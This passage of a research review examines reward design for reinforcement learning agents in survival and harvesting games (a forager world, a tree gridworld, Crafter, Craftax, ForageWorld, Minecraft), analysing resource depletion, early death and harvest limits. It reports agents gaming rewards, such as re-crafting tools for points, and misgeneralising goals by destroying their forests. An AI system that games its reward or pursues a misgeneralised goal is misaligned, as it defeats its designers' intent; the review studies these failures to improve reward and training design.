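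Still, the logarithm of energy has two weaknesses as a proxy for survival. First, it rewards stockpiling far more energy than the agent needs. An agent with 517 units receives 60% more reward per step than one with 50, although both are alive. Second, the greedy agent's total reward doesn't fall behind the moderate agent's until about step 545, so in a 500-step experiment the greedy agent would have the higher total even though it starved 100 steps before the end.

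Discounting favours the greedy life further, because the reward for stockpiling comes early and starvation comes late. The greedy life earns more than the moderate one whenever γ is below about 0.997, an effective horizon of roughly 300 steps. (By the rule for a single harvester, an agent rewarded for its catch would need a γ of at least 0.995 to conserve a stock growing at 0.5%.) Payne and colleagues do not state the γ of their Q-network, so it isn't clear whether it was below 0.997. At the common setting of 0.99, even a large penalty for starving at step 398 would have little effect on the agent's early choices.

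The logarithm makes no difference to a learner that looks only at the next step, because gathering always leaves the agent with more energy than not gathering, and more energy always means more reward. A reward of one point for each step alive would not favour greed, but it would give a short-sighted agent no reason to prefer moderation either. The best explanation for the lone forager's failure is therefore that it was a short-sighted learner with only one life, and that its reward favoured greed in such a learner.

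### A forest without resets

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, built a tree-cutting world whose reward is easier to defend. The agent moves around a grid of 10 by 10 squares that starts with ten trees. It sees the whole grid and earns +1 for each tree it chops down. If fewer than ten trees are standing, a new one may appear on a random empty square with probability

r = max(r_min, r_max × log(1 + n) / log(1 + n_max))

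where n is the number of trees now standing and n_max is 10. In the main experiment r_max was 0.3 and r_min was one in a million. Putting numbers into the formula shows how much depends on the last tree.

| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.288 | 3.5 steps |
| 6 | 0.243 | 4.1 steps |
| 3 | 0.173 | 5.8 steps |
| 1 | 0.087 | 11.5 steps |
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 steps |

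Reducing the forest from nine trees to one makes regrowth about three times slower, but cutting down the last tree makes it almost 90,000 times slower. An agent can therefore overharvest for a while with only a modest decline in income before it loses nearly everything.

A planner with a reasonably long horizon would leave the last tree standing. If we apply the rule for a single harvester and ignore walking time, leaving it is worthwhile when γ is above about 0.92. At γ = 0.99, the best policy keeps nine trees standing. So the reward is correct if the designer wants as many trees chopped as possible over the long run.

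The agent learned with V-MPO, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm that, like PPO, adjusts the policy directly. Shah and colleagues sped up training by running the agent in 256 copies of the world at once, all using the same policy. They never reset any of the copies.

They also measured the agent's tendency to chop trees when different numbers of trees were available. At various points in training, they placed the current policy in a separate 200-step test where felled trees returned immediately, so the number of trees stayed constant. They scored the result as an "affinity", where 0 means the agent chopped as many trees as a random policy would and 1 means as many as a policy that always goes for trees.

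Training went through four phases:

- At first the agent moved randomly and rarely chopped anything, so its worlds usually had all ten trees.
- As it became better at chopping, its reward rose to a peak. It still went for trees when only one to three were left, and most of the worlds lost every tree. A long period of almost no reward followed.
- The agent's affinity then fell to nearly zero when one to three trees were standing. Trees and reward both recovered.
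- Finally, it mostly left trees alone when there were six or fewer and chopped readily when there were seven or more. Its worlds usually held six to nine trees, close to the planner's nine.

Shah and colleagues plotted one randomly chosen run and reported the same pattern with other random seeds. When they set r_min to zero, so that no trees would regrow once all were gone, the agent still destroyed the forest and never recovered.

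The eventual recovery is strong evidence that neither the reward nor the discount factor caused the deforestation, because the agent ended up harvesting sustainably with the same reward and algorithm. The difference was that it had experienced what happens when trees are scarce, which it could only do by making them scarce.

However, the recovery also depended on conditions that might not exist in a real forest. In a single empty world, the next tree would take a million steps on average to appear. With 256 empty worlds, a tree appears in one of them about every 3,900 steps, and the shared policy can learn from it. The policy could also have learned from any world that still had trees. Payne's foragers each learned only from their own pasture and died when their energy ran out. The tree agent cannot die, so it could go a long time without reward.

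*Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization*, a 2024 course project by Andrews, describes an attempt to repeat the experiment. Shah and colleagues had not released code for this world, so Andrews rebuilt it from their paper's description using Procgen, OpenAI's collection of simple video games for testing agents, and made it available to others. The new version used drawn graphics instead of a grid of ones and zeros, and trained the agent with PPO instead of V-MPO. Andrews got training to work and recorded an agent learning to chop at around 100,000 steps, but left reproducing the deforestation result as the next step.

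### A wrong goal or missing knowledge?

Shah and colleagues classify the deforestation as goal misgeneralisation. This happens when an agent receives correct feedback during training but learns a different goal, which only becomes apparent when conditions change. They also replicated an earlier example by Di Langosco and colleagues in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it to the middle, the agent usually ran past it to the end.

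They separate this from specification gaming by adding a revealed objective, the one that best describes the agent's behaviour. A gap between the true objective and the reward leads to specification gaming, while a gap between the reward and the revealed objective is goal misgeneralisation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a system can have both gaps. For example, if the forest's designer had wanted a habitat for birds, rewarding the agent for felling trees would have been a mistake, and the agent could still have failed to chop them sustainably.

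Shah and colleagues treat everything the agent has experienced in the forest so far as its training data, with no separate test afterward. The agent itself changes the conditions by cutting down trees. While it was still unskilled at chopping, trees were plentiful and chopping faster always increased its reward. Its experience up to that point was equally consistent with the goals of chopping sustainably and chopping as fast as possible. The two goals lead to different actions only once trees become scarce.

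It is less clear that the agent had the wrong goal, since it may just not have known how trees grow. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from capability misgeneralisation, in which an agent acts incompetently under new conditions. Giving an incompetent agent a better model of how the world changes should help, but if the agent has the wrong goal, a better model could make things worse, because the agent would plan more competently towards that goal.

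Shah and colleagues' definition requires that the agent already be capable of the intended task, meaning that it could do the task well with a little extra training. They list the tree agent's capability as chopping at a given speed, and the agent could presumably have learned to chop more slowly quite easily. But sustainable chopping also requires knowing when to slow down. The agent took a long time to learn this, though that may be weak evidence that it was hard to learn, since a world without trees gave the agent almost nothing to learn from.

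One could test this by taking the agent at its peak reward, just before the forest collapsed, and training it briefly in worlds with one to three trees. If it quickly learned restraint, it would meet the definition. One could also give a planning agent an accurate model of regrowth and see whether it still cut down the last tree, as it would if it valued fast chopping for its own sake rather than felled trees over the long run. Shah and colleagues do not report either test for this world. They avoid part of the problem by defining goals through behaviour, without requiring the agent to represent a goal internally. That makes "chop as fast as possible" a fair description of what the agent did, but a designer still can't tell from it whether better knowledge would have prevented the damage.

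Missing knowledge seems the simpler explanation for the depletion. The agent had never seen an empty forest, and it changed its behaviour under the same reward once it had experienced enough scarcity. If so, the cause was irreversible damage during learning, though a tiny chance of regrowth and 256 forests to learn from made the problem less severe here.

Training in longer episodes may prevent such failures, as Shah and colleagues' other survival-like world, Monster Gridworld, suggests. The agent earns +1 for collecting an apple and −1 for colliding with a monster, and it can pick up shields that destroy monsters on contact. One agent was trained in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested in 200-step episodes. After it had destroyed the monsters, it kept collecting shields it no longer needed and missed apples. An agent trained in 100-step episodes had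 enough experience without monsters to avoid this mistake, and behaved almost identically to one trained in 200-step episodes.

The equivalent in the forest would be to start some worlds with only one, two or three trees, so that the agent learned about scarcity before causing it. This would be easy in a simulation, but for a world that cannot be reset, the designer would first need a good enough simulation of it, including how the resource behaves when it is nearly gone. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty with training on more diverse situations is anticipating all the relevant variation before deployment. They also designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, so the forest example shows that an agent with a correct reward can destroy its resource while learning, but not how often this would happen elsewhere.

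## Achievement points and staying alive in Crafter and Craftax

In Crafter, a survival game that researchers use to test reinforcement learning agents, an agent can die with food and water nearby, unlike Payne's foragers, which starved because they had emptied their pasture. The Crafter agent gets nearly all of its reward for doing things for the first time and very little for staying alive, so it lets its own health run down.

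### Rules and rewards

Hafner introduced Crafter in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2022) as a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft but simpler. Each episode takes place in a new world of 64 by 64 squares, with grassland, forests, lakes, mountains and caves. The agent sees only the squares around it.

The agent has levels of health, food, water and rest (which later versions call energy). The last three fall over time, and the agent restores them by eating cows or fruit it has grown, drinking from lakes, and sleeping where monsters can't reach it. If any of the three reaches zero, the agent starts losing health. Zombies and skeletons also reduce its health, and lava kills it. Health recovers while the agent is not hungry, thirsty or tired. The episode ends when health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps. Hunting does not wipe out the cows, because the game keeps adding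 new ones.

The agent can also gather materials and make tools, and most tools depend on earlier ones. To collect a diamond, for example, it needs an iron pickaxe, which requires wood, coal, iron, a table and a furnace. The furnace requires stone, and the agent needs a wooden pickaxe to mine stone. Crafter has 22 achievements, from collecting wood to collecting a diamond.

The reward has two parts:

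- +1 the first time in an episode that the agent unlocks each achievement
- −0.1 for each health point lost, and +0.1 for each health point regained

Crafter has no separate penalty for dying because, according to Hafner, the loss of health already penalises it. Health has a maximum of 9 points, so the health part of the reward can lower an episode's total by at most 0.9. Rounding the total up therefore gives the number of achievements unlocked. This makes achievements easy to count, but it also means that losing all 9 health points takes away less reward than a single achievement adds.

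Researchers also compare agents by the Crafter score, which combines the success rates for the 22 achievements:

S = exp((1/22) Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)) − 1

where sᵢ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement i. The logarithm gives most credit for rare successes, so raising diamonds from 0% to 1% counts for more than raising wood from 90% to 95%. An agent that always unlocks 21 achievements and never the last one scores about 81. Survival time doesn't appear in the formula. An agent that unlocks everything and dies on the next step scores the same as one that lives for another 9,000 steps.

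In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) rewrote Crafter to run about 250 times faster. Their version, Craftax-Classic, keeps the 22 achievements and the same reward. They also built a much larger game, Craftax, with nine floors, 19 kinds of creature and 65 achievements. Its health reward is still 0.1 per point, but an achievement is worth 1, 3, 5 or 8 points depending on its difficulty.

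Matthews and colleagues chose these values because a flat +1 had made agents too cautious. The agents usually died soon after descending into the dungeons, so they learned to stay out of them. An agent can therefore learn to avoid danger without a death penalty, but only while it still has achievements to unlock that dying would prevent it from reaching.

### What staying alive is worth

The table below is calculated from Crafter's rules for an agent that has nine health points and has unlocked all the achievements or all but one. The last column discounts each reward with γ = 0.99.

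| What happens next | Total reward | Value now |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stays at full health until the time limit | 0 | 0 |
| It loses three health points now and regains them 50 steps later | 0 | −0.12 |
| It dies now | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| It dies 500 steps from now | −0.9 | −0.006 |
| It unlocks one last achievement 500 steps from now and stays healthy | +1 | +0.007 |

The reward never favors dying. Even with nothing left to unlock, a perfect planner would stay alive, because a reward of 0 is better than −0.9. But that difference is only about 4% of the 22 points available from achievements, and eating, drinking and building shelters earn nothing except through their effect on health. A learner could easily fail to learn from such a weak signal, or stop maintaining its health as it learns to unlock achievements faster.

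Discounting weakens the signal further and reduces the value of distant achievements. The agent therefore has little incentive to stay alive for them, even though they would add to its reward.

### A penalty for dying

For *CrafterDojo*, Park, Cho and Ahn (2025) needed long recordings of skilled play to train other networks by imitation. They trained expert agents in Craftax-Classic for 10 billion steps, using PPO with a memory and γ = 0.99, and subtracted 10 points when an episode ended in death but not when it reached the time limit.

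Without the penalty, the expert ended its episodes early once it could unlock nothing more. With the penalty, it lived longer and also had a higher Crafter score. Park and colleagues then trained separate networks to imitate experts with different rewards, and tested each network for 100 episodes. The imitators inherited the difference:

| Reward of the imitated expert | Crafter score | Average episode length | Tools re-crafted per episode |
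|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter's own reward | 77.7 | 324 steps | 0.2 |
| With a death penalty of 10 | 97.8 | 7,191 steps | 7.6 |
| With the penalty and 0.1 per item gained | 94.2 | 5,398 steps | 39.5 |

With the penalty, episodes were about 22 times longer. The agents also learned new ways to protect themselves, such as building a shelter on water before sleeping and placing stones to block arrows. But in the recordings that Park and colleagues used by default, which come from the two experts trained with the penalty, about half of all actions did nothing, and the agent was asleep for almost half of those.

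The penalty could prolong life by thousands of steps, even though the effective horizon was only about 100, because the agent can usually deal with each threat shortly before it becomes fatal. If an agent is 20 steps from dying of hunger or thirst, the penalty still has 82% of its weight, and a cow or a lake may be close enough to save it. Reacting this late would not have worked in Payne's pasture, where the agent had to stop gathering long before it ran short of energy.

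The higher score doesn't fully fit Park and colleagues' explanation that the expert stopped when it had nothing left to unlock. If the unpenalised expert had unlocked everything, a longer life could not have improved its score. They also say that longer survival gave the expert time to find diamonds and wait for crops to ripen, and their expert agents needed a median of 712 steps to get a diamond. The unpenalised expert probably often died when it had unlocked everything it could get quickly but still had one or two slow achievements left.

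If so, early death had two causes. Crafter's reward gives survival little weight of its own, and the learner discounted future rewards too heavily to value survival for the sake of a distant achievement. The +1 for a diamond 400 steps away is worth less than 0.02 at γ = 0.99, but 0.67 at γ = 0.999. One could train the expert on Crafter's own reward with the higher γ. If it lived long enough to unlock the slow achievements and then died, that would separate the effect of discounting from the effect of the reward.

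An agent penalised for dying still has to learn how to survive. When Park and colleagues recorded the penalised expert after only 500 million training steps, agents trained to imitate it lived for an average of 436 steps and scored 64.8. With recordings made after a billion training steps, the imitators lived for an average of 5,527 steps. An early death is therefore not enough to show that the reward is wrong, because a poorly trained agent with a heavy death penalty can die almost as early as a well-trained agent without one.

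The last row of the table shows how an additional reward can create a new distraction. Park and colleagues added 0.1 for each item the agent gained and subtracted 0.1 for each item it used up by placing it, so that it couldn't earn points by putting down a stone and mining it again. They subtracted nothing for materials used in crafting, because they wanted the agent to make tools. The agent therefore earned points for making a second iron pickaxe. Imitators of this expert re-crafted tools five times as often as imitators of the expert with only the death penalty, and their episodes were 25% shorter.

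Park and colleagues wanted this behaviour because it made the recordings more varied. If the true objective had been a long life with a sensible stock of tools, the same behaviour would have been specification gaming. The reward also has no limit on how many items count towards it, unlike a rule that caps harvested wood.

### Current results and missing survival times

Trained agents come close to the maximum score in the simpler game. Matthews and colleagues report that PPO reached about 90% of the maximum reward in Craftax-Classic after a billion steps, and the penalised experts of Park and colleagues averaged a Crafter score of 97.3. Human experts scored 50.5 in Hafner's tests, but they played from images, while the trained experts received an exact description of their surroundings.

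The full game is much harder. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025) calls it unsolved and reports that the best agent averages 18% of the maximum reward. According to *CODE-SHARP* (2026), no trained algorithm is known to have got past the first four of the nine levels.

These figures don't measure how long the agents survived. Matthews and colleagues compared agents by reward in their main challenge, which allows a billion training steps, and later work has done the same. *PACE* (2026), for example, tests agents on 20 unseen Craftax levels and reports only reward. An agent that earned 90% of the maximum reward could have died after 600 steps or still been alive at step 10,000.

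*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes a standard PPO agent trained in Craftax-Classic for 10 billion steps. The agent unlocked almost every achievement in each episode and collected a diamond in 35% of episodes. But the median episode lasted only 632 steps, and just five of 10,000 episodes reached the 10,000-step limit.

In the default recordings from Park and colleagues, 69% of episodes reached the same limit. The death penalty probably explains much of this difference, but their experts also had a memory, which helps an agent return to food and water. Both agents would look highly capable in a list of achievements, even though one almost never survived an episode and the other usually did.

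### Rewarding reserves

A death penalty signals failure without indicating what the agent should have done earlier, so a designer can instead reward the agent throughout its life for behaviour that keeps it alive.

In *Eden*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021) compared several such rewards in an earlier survival game, where a PPO agent hunted pigs and collected water. One reward assigned a value to every action, another rewarded only eating and drinking, and a third gave a fixed penalty at the end of the episode. When the agent's food and water reserves would last 100 steps if it did nothing, the three rewards led to similar lifetimes. With larger reserves, the per-action reward generally worked best.

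If every life ends in death and incurs the same end-of-episode penalty, the penalty gives an undiscounted agent no reason to prefer a long life to a short one. Only discounting makes a later death better, and that advantage becomes very small when death is hundreds of steps away. Crafter's time limit avoids this problem because an agent that reaches it escapes the penalty.

But frequent rewards are also easier to get wrong. When Chen and colleagues made the every-action reward misleading by changing some of its values, the agents' lifetimes soon fell sharply. Their total reward dropped only slightly, so someone watching only the reward would hardly have noticed the problem.

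Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, rewarded the agent for its condition instead of its actions. They modified Craftax to create ForageWorld, a world of 96 by 96 squares in which the agent has to find food and avoid predators. Its reward at each step is

R = 0.1 × (1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5))

where the sign is +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. The paper explains that the agent receives a positive reward only when all four levels are above half. The equation is more lenient than that. It gives 0.5 when all four levels are above 5, but still gives 0.3 when one is below and 0.1 when two are below. If the software follows the equation, an agent can neglect one level completely and still receive 60% of the maximum reward, at least until the neglect kills it.

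Either way, ForageWorld's reward does not encourage overconsumption. Raising food from 4 to 6 increases the reward, but raising it from 6 to 9 has no effect on it. A larger reserve benefits the agent only if it helps the agent stay above the threshold later. Payne's foragers, by contrast, received more reward for every extra unit of energy, however much they already had. ForageWorld does not penalise excess, though, so it lacks the upper bound of a full homeostatic objective.

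This reward also gives the agent a continuing incentive to survive. At γ = 0.99, an agent that could keep all four levels above the threshold forever would have a discounted future reward of 50 points. For an agent in Crafter with perfect health and nothing left to unlock, that figure is zero.

However, the equation creates the opposite incentive for an agent in very poor condition. The agent loses 0.1 per step if only one level is above 5, and 0.3 if all four are below. An agent with no prospect of recovery would therefore earn more by dying sooner. This may rarely matter in practice, since a healthy agent has a strong reason to avoid that state, but an untrained agent spends more time in it.

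### Leaving and revisiting food patches

Food in ForageWorld comes from cows that appear at fixed places and then wander. Lakes never run dry, but the total number of cows in the world is limited, so an agent that eats several in one place can leave that area without food for a while. It then has to find food elsewhere and perhaps come back later.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues used 3 billion steps to train PPO agents with memory. Early in training, the agents mostly stayed near their starting point. Later they learned to explore a new world in widening loops and then return directly to places where they had found food. Trained agents ate about once every 95 steps and slept for about a quarter of the time. Agents without memory got stuck in small loops and died much earlier.

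To find out how agents chose where to go next, Simmons-Edler and colleagues looked at the situation 50 steps before each meal and used a regression to compare the patch the agent chose with the others it knew. The agents preferred patches that they had visited more recently and where they had eaten less often, seen more cows and met fewer predators.

The agents may have preferred patches with fewer earlier meals because they had learned to avoid depleted places, so the preference doesn't show that they were conserving food. Leaving an empty patch is the best choice even for an agent that seeks only its next meal. The cows also return whether or not the agent limits its eating, so agents in ForageWorld can't permanently use up their food.

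The experiment also does not show that the threshold reward caused the moderate eating, because Simmons-Edler and colleagues did not compare it with a reward for each meal. The agents may have eaten every 95 steps because that was how often they became hungry. One could test the reward's effect by training a second group with a reward that keeps rising with the food level and checking whether those agents eat more often and empty more patches.

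### Retraining a Minecraft agent

The Crafter and ForageWorld agents learned from scratch. Some researchers have instead tried to teach survival to an existing Minecraft agent that had learned to play by imitating videos of human players and then trained to obtain a diamond pickaxe.

The new reward gave the agent 0.0002 points for each step alive, 2 for entering an unexplored area of 4 by 4 blocks and 100 for discovering a new type of landscape. It subtracted 2 for each point of damage and 300 for dying. Despite its purpose, it gave very little for staying alive. Discovering one new type of landscape earned as much as staying alive for 500,000 steps, or about seven hours of play. The agent's main reasons to survive were the penalty for death and the chance to explore further.

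The researchers also started 70% of episodes at night, because an agent that died at night would otherwise tend to restart in daylight and get too little practice with the most dangerous part of the game. They reported that the trained agent explored new areas, avoided monsters, drowning and falls, and adapted to day and night. Because these are observations of behaviour, the improvement is hard to compare with the survival times in Crafter.

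Two other experiments went badly. In one, the agent earned 1, 5 or 25 points per item, depending on its rarity, with no reward for surviving. The researchers hoped it would learn to stay alive to collect more. It gathered items well but kept dying from hunger or at night.

In the other experiment, the researchers tried to teach the agent to make an iron sword in five phases, rewarding it in each phase for the materials it needed. The agent either kept its old behaviour or began to wander at random. They suggested that it had become a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that pursues a different goal from the one its training rewards. They called this a failure of inner alignment, which is closely related to goal misgeneralisation.

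The evidence for this is weak. Each phase lasted only 10,000 game ticks, about eight minutes of play, in ten copies of the game. The researchers acknowledged that the agent was unlikely to come across the necessary actions by chance, and without them it would earn no reward to learn from. The training method also penalised departures from the agent's previous behaviour. A strong penalty would preserve that behaviour, while a weak one could let it deteriorate before the agent learned anything better. Both outcomes occurred, and neither requires the agent to have a goal of its own.

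The sword reward also had a problem. It subtracted 50 points for death and, to encourage speed, 0.1 points for every tick, so the time penalty equaled the death penalty after 500 ticks, or 25 seconds. Ignoring discounting, an agent that couldn't find any of the materials would have scored higher by dying at once than by searching for more than 25 seconds.

Lack of skill is the most likely explanation for the item-collecting agent's behaviour. Its reward favoured survival indirectly, since a dead agent collects nothing, but the researchers noted that the original agent knew little about finding food or building shelters. To show that it was pursuing an old goal, they would have needed to make that goal conflict with the new reward and find that the agent pursued the old goal competently, even when it had to use unfamiliar means.

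## Wood harvesting beyond a limit in Craftax

A designer who expects an agent to take too much of a resource can set a limit and penalise the agent for exceeding it. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) did this with wood in Craftax and compared four ways of training agents to respect the limit. Agents that earned about the same reward differed in how far they exceeded the limit in their worst episodes. But the limit doesn't depend on how many trees are left, so an agent can obey it without preserving a forest.

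### The rules and the unconstrained agent

Singh and colleagues kept Craftax's own reward, which comes mostly from unlocking achievements, and added three rules that they call dilemmas. They trained agents on one rule at a time.

- In Sustainability, the agent may harvest 8 units of wood per episode, and every further unit is a violation.
- In No Killing, it is a violation to kill a passive creature, such as a cow, bat or snail.
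- In Proportional Force, it is a violation to kill a hostile creature that was more than five squares away.

A program called the detector checks each step of the game for violations. For the killing rules, it compares the creatures alive before and after the step. Craftax's achievement records would not be enough, because they register only the first kill of each type in an episode. During training, a violation reduces the agent's reward by 10 points. During testing, the detector only counts violations, without changing the reward or ending the episode.

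Singh and colleagues trained every agent with PPO for a billion steps, using a recurrent network to give it memory. They trained three agents with different random seeds for each setting, making 183 runs in total. They set the discount factor γ to 0.99 in all but 18 runs, which used γ = 1. They tested each setting over about 2,400 completed episodes. Dividing the total testing time by that number gives an average episode length of about 330 steps.

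The unconstrained agent, which had no penalty, earned about 37 of a possible 226 points per episode. It killed a passive creature in 95% of episodes and exceeded the wood limit by about 5 units per episode. It broke the third rule, Proportional Force, only about once in 220 episodes, so results on that rule reveal little about how to train restraint.

### Why the agent wants more than eight units

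Craftax rewards the agent for collecting its first unit of wood but not for collecting more. Extra wood is valuable only because the agent can make things with it. An experimenter can easily change the reward. For example, *CLAW* (2026) describes a task in the older game Crafter, called Greedy Wood Collection, that removes the other achievement rewards and adds 1 point for each further unit of wood.

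*Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) lists the game's recipes. A crafting table requires 2 wood, and a pickaxe or sword requires 1, whether it is made of wood, stone, iron or diamond. The table and the six tools below diamond therefore require 8 wood in total. The two diamond tools, a batch of arrows and a batch of torches would bring the total to 12, and a second table elsewhere would require 2 more.

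The unconstrained agent harvests about 13 units of wood per episode if it usually reaches the limit. This is close to what a player would need to make one of everything, so it is weak evidence that the agent takes more than it needs. Singh and colleagues warn in their introduction that an agent rewarded only for progress will "strip a forest bare", but they measured units of wood harvested, not trees left standing. They chose the limit of 8 because it was below the unconstrained agent's usual harvest, so it would affect the agent's behaviour.

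Each unit of wood over the limit is worth an estimated 1.1 points to the agent, so without a penalty even a perfect planner would exceed the limit. If the designer's true objective includes the limit, the reward is misspecified, and a more patient learner would not fix that.

### Four ways to train restraint

The simplest method adds the penalty of −10 to the game reward. Singh and colleagues tried three versions, which end the episode at the first violation, end it at the fourth, or let it continue regardless. Ending the episode punishes a violation more heavily, because the agent also loses any reward it would have earned afterwards.

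The second method is a weighted sum, which multiplies the penalty by a weight between 0.1 and 10. If the game reward keeps a weight of 1, a violation subtracts between 1 and 100 points. At the lowest weight, an extra unit of wood earns about 1.1 points and incurs a penalty of 1, so the agent still gains slightly by taking it. At the next weight, 0.3, the penalty rises to 3 points and the agent loses by taking the wood.

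With the third method, a Lagrangian constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable average number of violations instead of a price. The algorithm then finds the price by repeating

λ ← λ + η(Ĉ − d)

where λ is the cost of a violation, Ĉ is the average number of violations in recent episodes, d is the allowed average and η sets the size of the adjustment. If the agent averages three violations and d is 1, the cost rises. If it averages less than one, the cost falls, though never below zero. Singh and colleagues tested allowances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 violations per episode.

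The fourth method scores each episode by its own totals:

U = σ(12(k + 0.5 − v))R − cv

Here R is the game reward for the whole episode, v is the number of violations, k is the number allowed and c is a small penalty for each violation. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is close to 1 while the agent stays within the allowed number of violations and close to 0 once it exceeds that number. The table shows the result for an episode with a game reward of 34, one allowed violation and a penalty of 1 per violation.

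| Violations | Share of game reward kept | Episode's score U |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 34.0 |
| 1 | 99.8% | 32.9 |
| 2 | 0.2% | −1.9 |
| 3 | 0% | −3.0 |

In Sustainability, this agent can harvest a ninth unit of wood for 1 point, but it loses nearly everything it has earned if it harvests a tenth. Singh and colleagues also trained a stricter version with no allowance and a penalty of 10. In another version, a small network learned the scoring rule from pairs of episodes that they had ranked using their own rule.

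PPO needs a reward at every step, so the algorithm calculates U for the episode so far and rewards the agent with the change in U since the previous step. An agent with 30 points and one violation loses about 31 points when it commits a second violation. The agent also observes its running totals, because the best action depends on how much of the allowance it has used.

These changes add up to the episode's final score only if γ = 1. At γ = 0.99, an agent that breaks the limit early gets too small a penalty. If it has earned only 2 points when it commits its second violation, it loses 3 points immediately. Its later achievements will also count for almost nothing, but discounting shrinks this loss. Singh and colleagues compared the two values of γ and found that the approximation lowered return by about 3 points on No Killing but improved the result on Sustainability.

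### Measuring the worst episodes

Suppose one agent commits no violations in its first episode and ten in its second, while another commits five in each. Both average five violations per episode. If their game rewards are also equal, both get the same score under a weighted sum, and both satisfy a Lagrangian constraint with an allowance of five.

In Sustainability, the first agent would harvest 8 units in one episode and 18 in the next, while the second would harvest 13 in each. Both average 13 units, but their effects on a forest could differ greatly. If each episode began with 18 trees that yielded one unit each and did not grow back, the first agent would cut down every tree in its second episode, while the second agent would leave five standing in each.

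Singh and colleagues therefore report the worst-decile mean, the average number of violations in the worst 10% of episodes (240 of 2,400). If the two agents kept repeating their pairs of episodes, the first would have a worst-decile mean of 10 and the second would have 5.

However, the per-episode score can be higher for the agent with the worse result. Suppose the game reward is 34 in every episode, the allowance is one violation, and the penalty is 1 point for each violation beyond it. The first agent scores 34 and −10, an average of 12, and the second scores −5 both times. The formula scores every episode separately, but training maximises the average score, so a clean episode can offset a terrible one. The agent also loses only 1 point for each violation beyond the allowance, however many it has already committed.

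The order reverses if the designer allows five violations per episode. The second agent then keeps its game reward in both episodes and averages about 29, while the first still averages 12. The method therefore suits cases where the goal is to keep as many episodes as possible within a known safe limit. If the damage keeps growing beyond that limit, the designer also needs a penalty that increases with the excess.

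### What the four methods achieved

The four methods performed similarly when judged only by average reward and average violations. For No Killing, avoiding nearly all violations reduced the agent's return from about 37 to between 31 and 32, a loss of roughly 16%. Singh and colleagues give no corresponding figure for Sustainability, so this loss should not be taken as the effect of harvesting less wood.

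A shortage of food may cause some of the loss in No Killing. Singh and colleagues suggest farming as an alternative to killing animals, but according to Pappalardo and colleagues, a planted crop takes 600 steps to ripen, which is longer than the average episode of 330 steps.

Singh and colleagues compared the worst episodes of agents with similar returns. The agents scored by episode in this table were allowed one violation.

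| Rule and training method | Mean return | Worst-decile violations | Episodes reported as over one violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Killing, per-episode score | 34.2 | 1.04 | 0.4% |
| No Killing, Lagrangian | 34.3 | 1.14 | 1.3% |
| No Killing, weighted sum | 35.3 | 2.20 | 13.8% |
| Sustainability, per-episode score | about 34.5 | 1.14 | 10% |
| Sustainability, Lagrangian | about 34.5 | 3.73 | 55% |

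In No Killing, the per-episode method kept the agent within its allowance in 99.6% of episodes. The agent seldom killed more than one creature, but it killed at least one in 56% of episodes, compared with 48% for the Lagrangian agent, so the method did not make violations rarer overall. The method's advantage is small over the Lagrangian agent and much larger over the weighted sum.

Singh and colleagues also gave some weighted-sum agents the same running totals, to check whether the extra information explained the difference. These agents had a worst-decile mean of 1.12, compared with 1.18 for an ordinary weighted-sum agent with a similar return. This supports the conclusion that the scoring method mattered more than the information. With a weighted sum, a second violation lowers the score as much as the first, so the agent has little reason to keep track.

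The difference looks much larger in Sustainability, but the evidence is weaker, partly because the reported figures for the per-episode agent are inconsistent. If 10% of its episodes had more than one violation, the worst 10% would average at least two violations, but the reported average is 1.14. The 10% may refer to episodes with at least one violation, or the figures may be averages of separate results for the three seeds.

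On either interpretation, the Lagrangian agent must also have committed more violations on average. If the percentages refer to at least one violation, the per-episode agent averaged about 0.11 violations and the Lagrangian agent at least 0.8. The comparison therefore does not isolate the difference in their worst cases.

Singh and colleagues argue that a per-episode method should not beat well-tuned linear methods on averages, and that if it appears to, the other methods were poorly tuned. By that standard, the Lagrangian agent was a weak baseline. They do not state its allowance, and they report that one setting of the weighted sum had the best averages in this range. That setting's worst-decile mean would have been a more useful comparison, but they say only that the difference was in the same direction as in No Killing.

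The per-episode agent also had little incentive to commit the one violation it was allowed. An extra unit of wood was worth about 1.1 points and the penalty for taking it was 1, leaving a gain of only 0.1. The incentive was stronger in No Killing, where a violation was worth about 2.5 points. In Sustainability, the small penalty alone might have prevented much of the overharvesting, even if a second violation would not have wiped out the game reward.

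One of the Sustainability seeds collapsed during training, which matters because each setting has only three. Singh and colleagues do not say which method this affected, and they give no margin of error for the comparison. The No Killing result is therefore better evidence for per-episode training than the Sustainability result. The Sustainability experiment is worth repeating with more seeds and a higher value for extra wood.

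Some violations in Sustainability may also be failures of memory. The agent's inventory shows how much wood it is carrying but not how much it has already used, and the running total of penalties stays at zero until the ninth unit, so the agent has to remember its first eight harvests. An experimenter could add a count of harvested wood to the observations and see whether violations fall. A fall would indicate that the agent had lost count rather than chosen to exceed the limit.

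### A harvest limit without an ecology

Published descriptions of Craftax do not make clear whether a tree disappears when the agent cuts it. Matthews and colleagues do not specify this in their paper on the game. Pappalardo and colleagues explain that a tree yields one unit of wood, that crops grow back after the agent eats them and that water never runs out, but they do not mention trees growing back or clearly state whether a cut tree remains.

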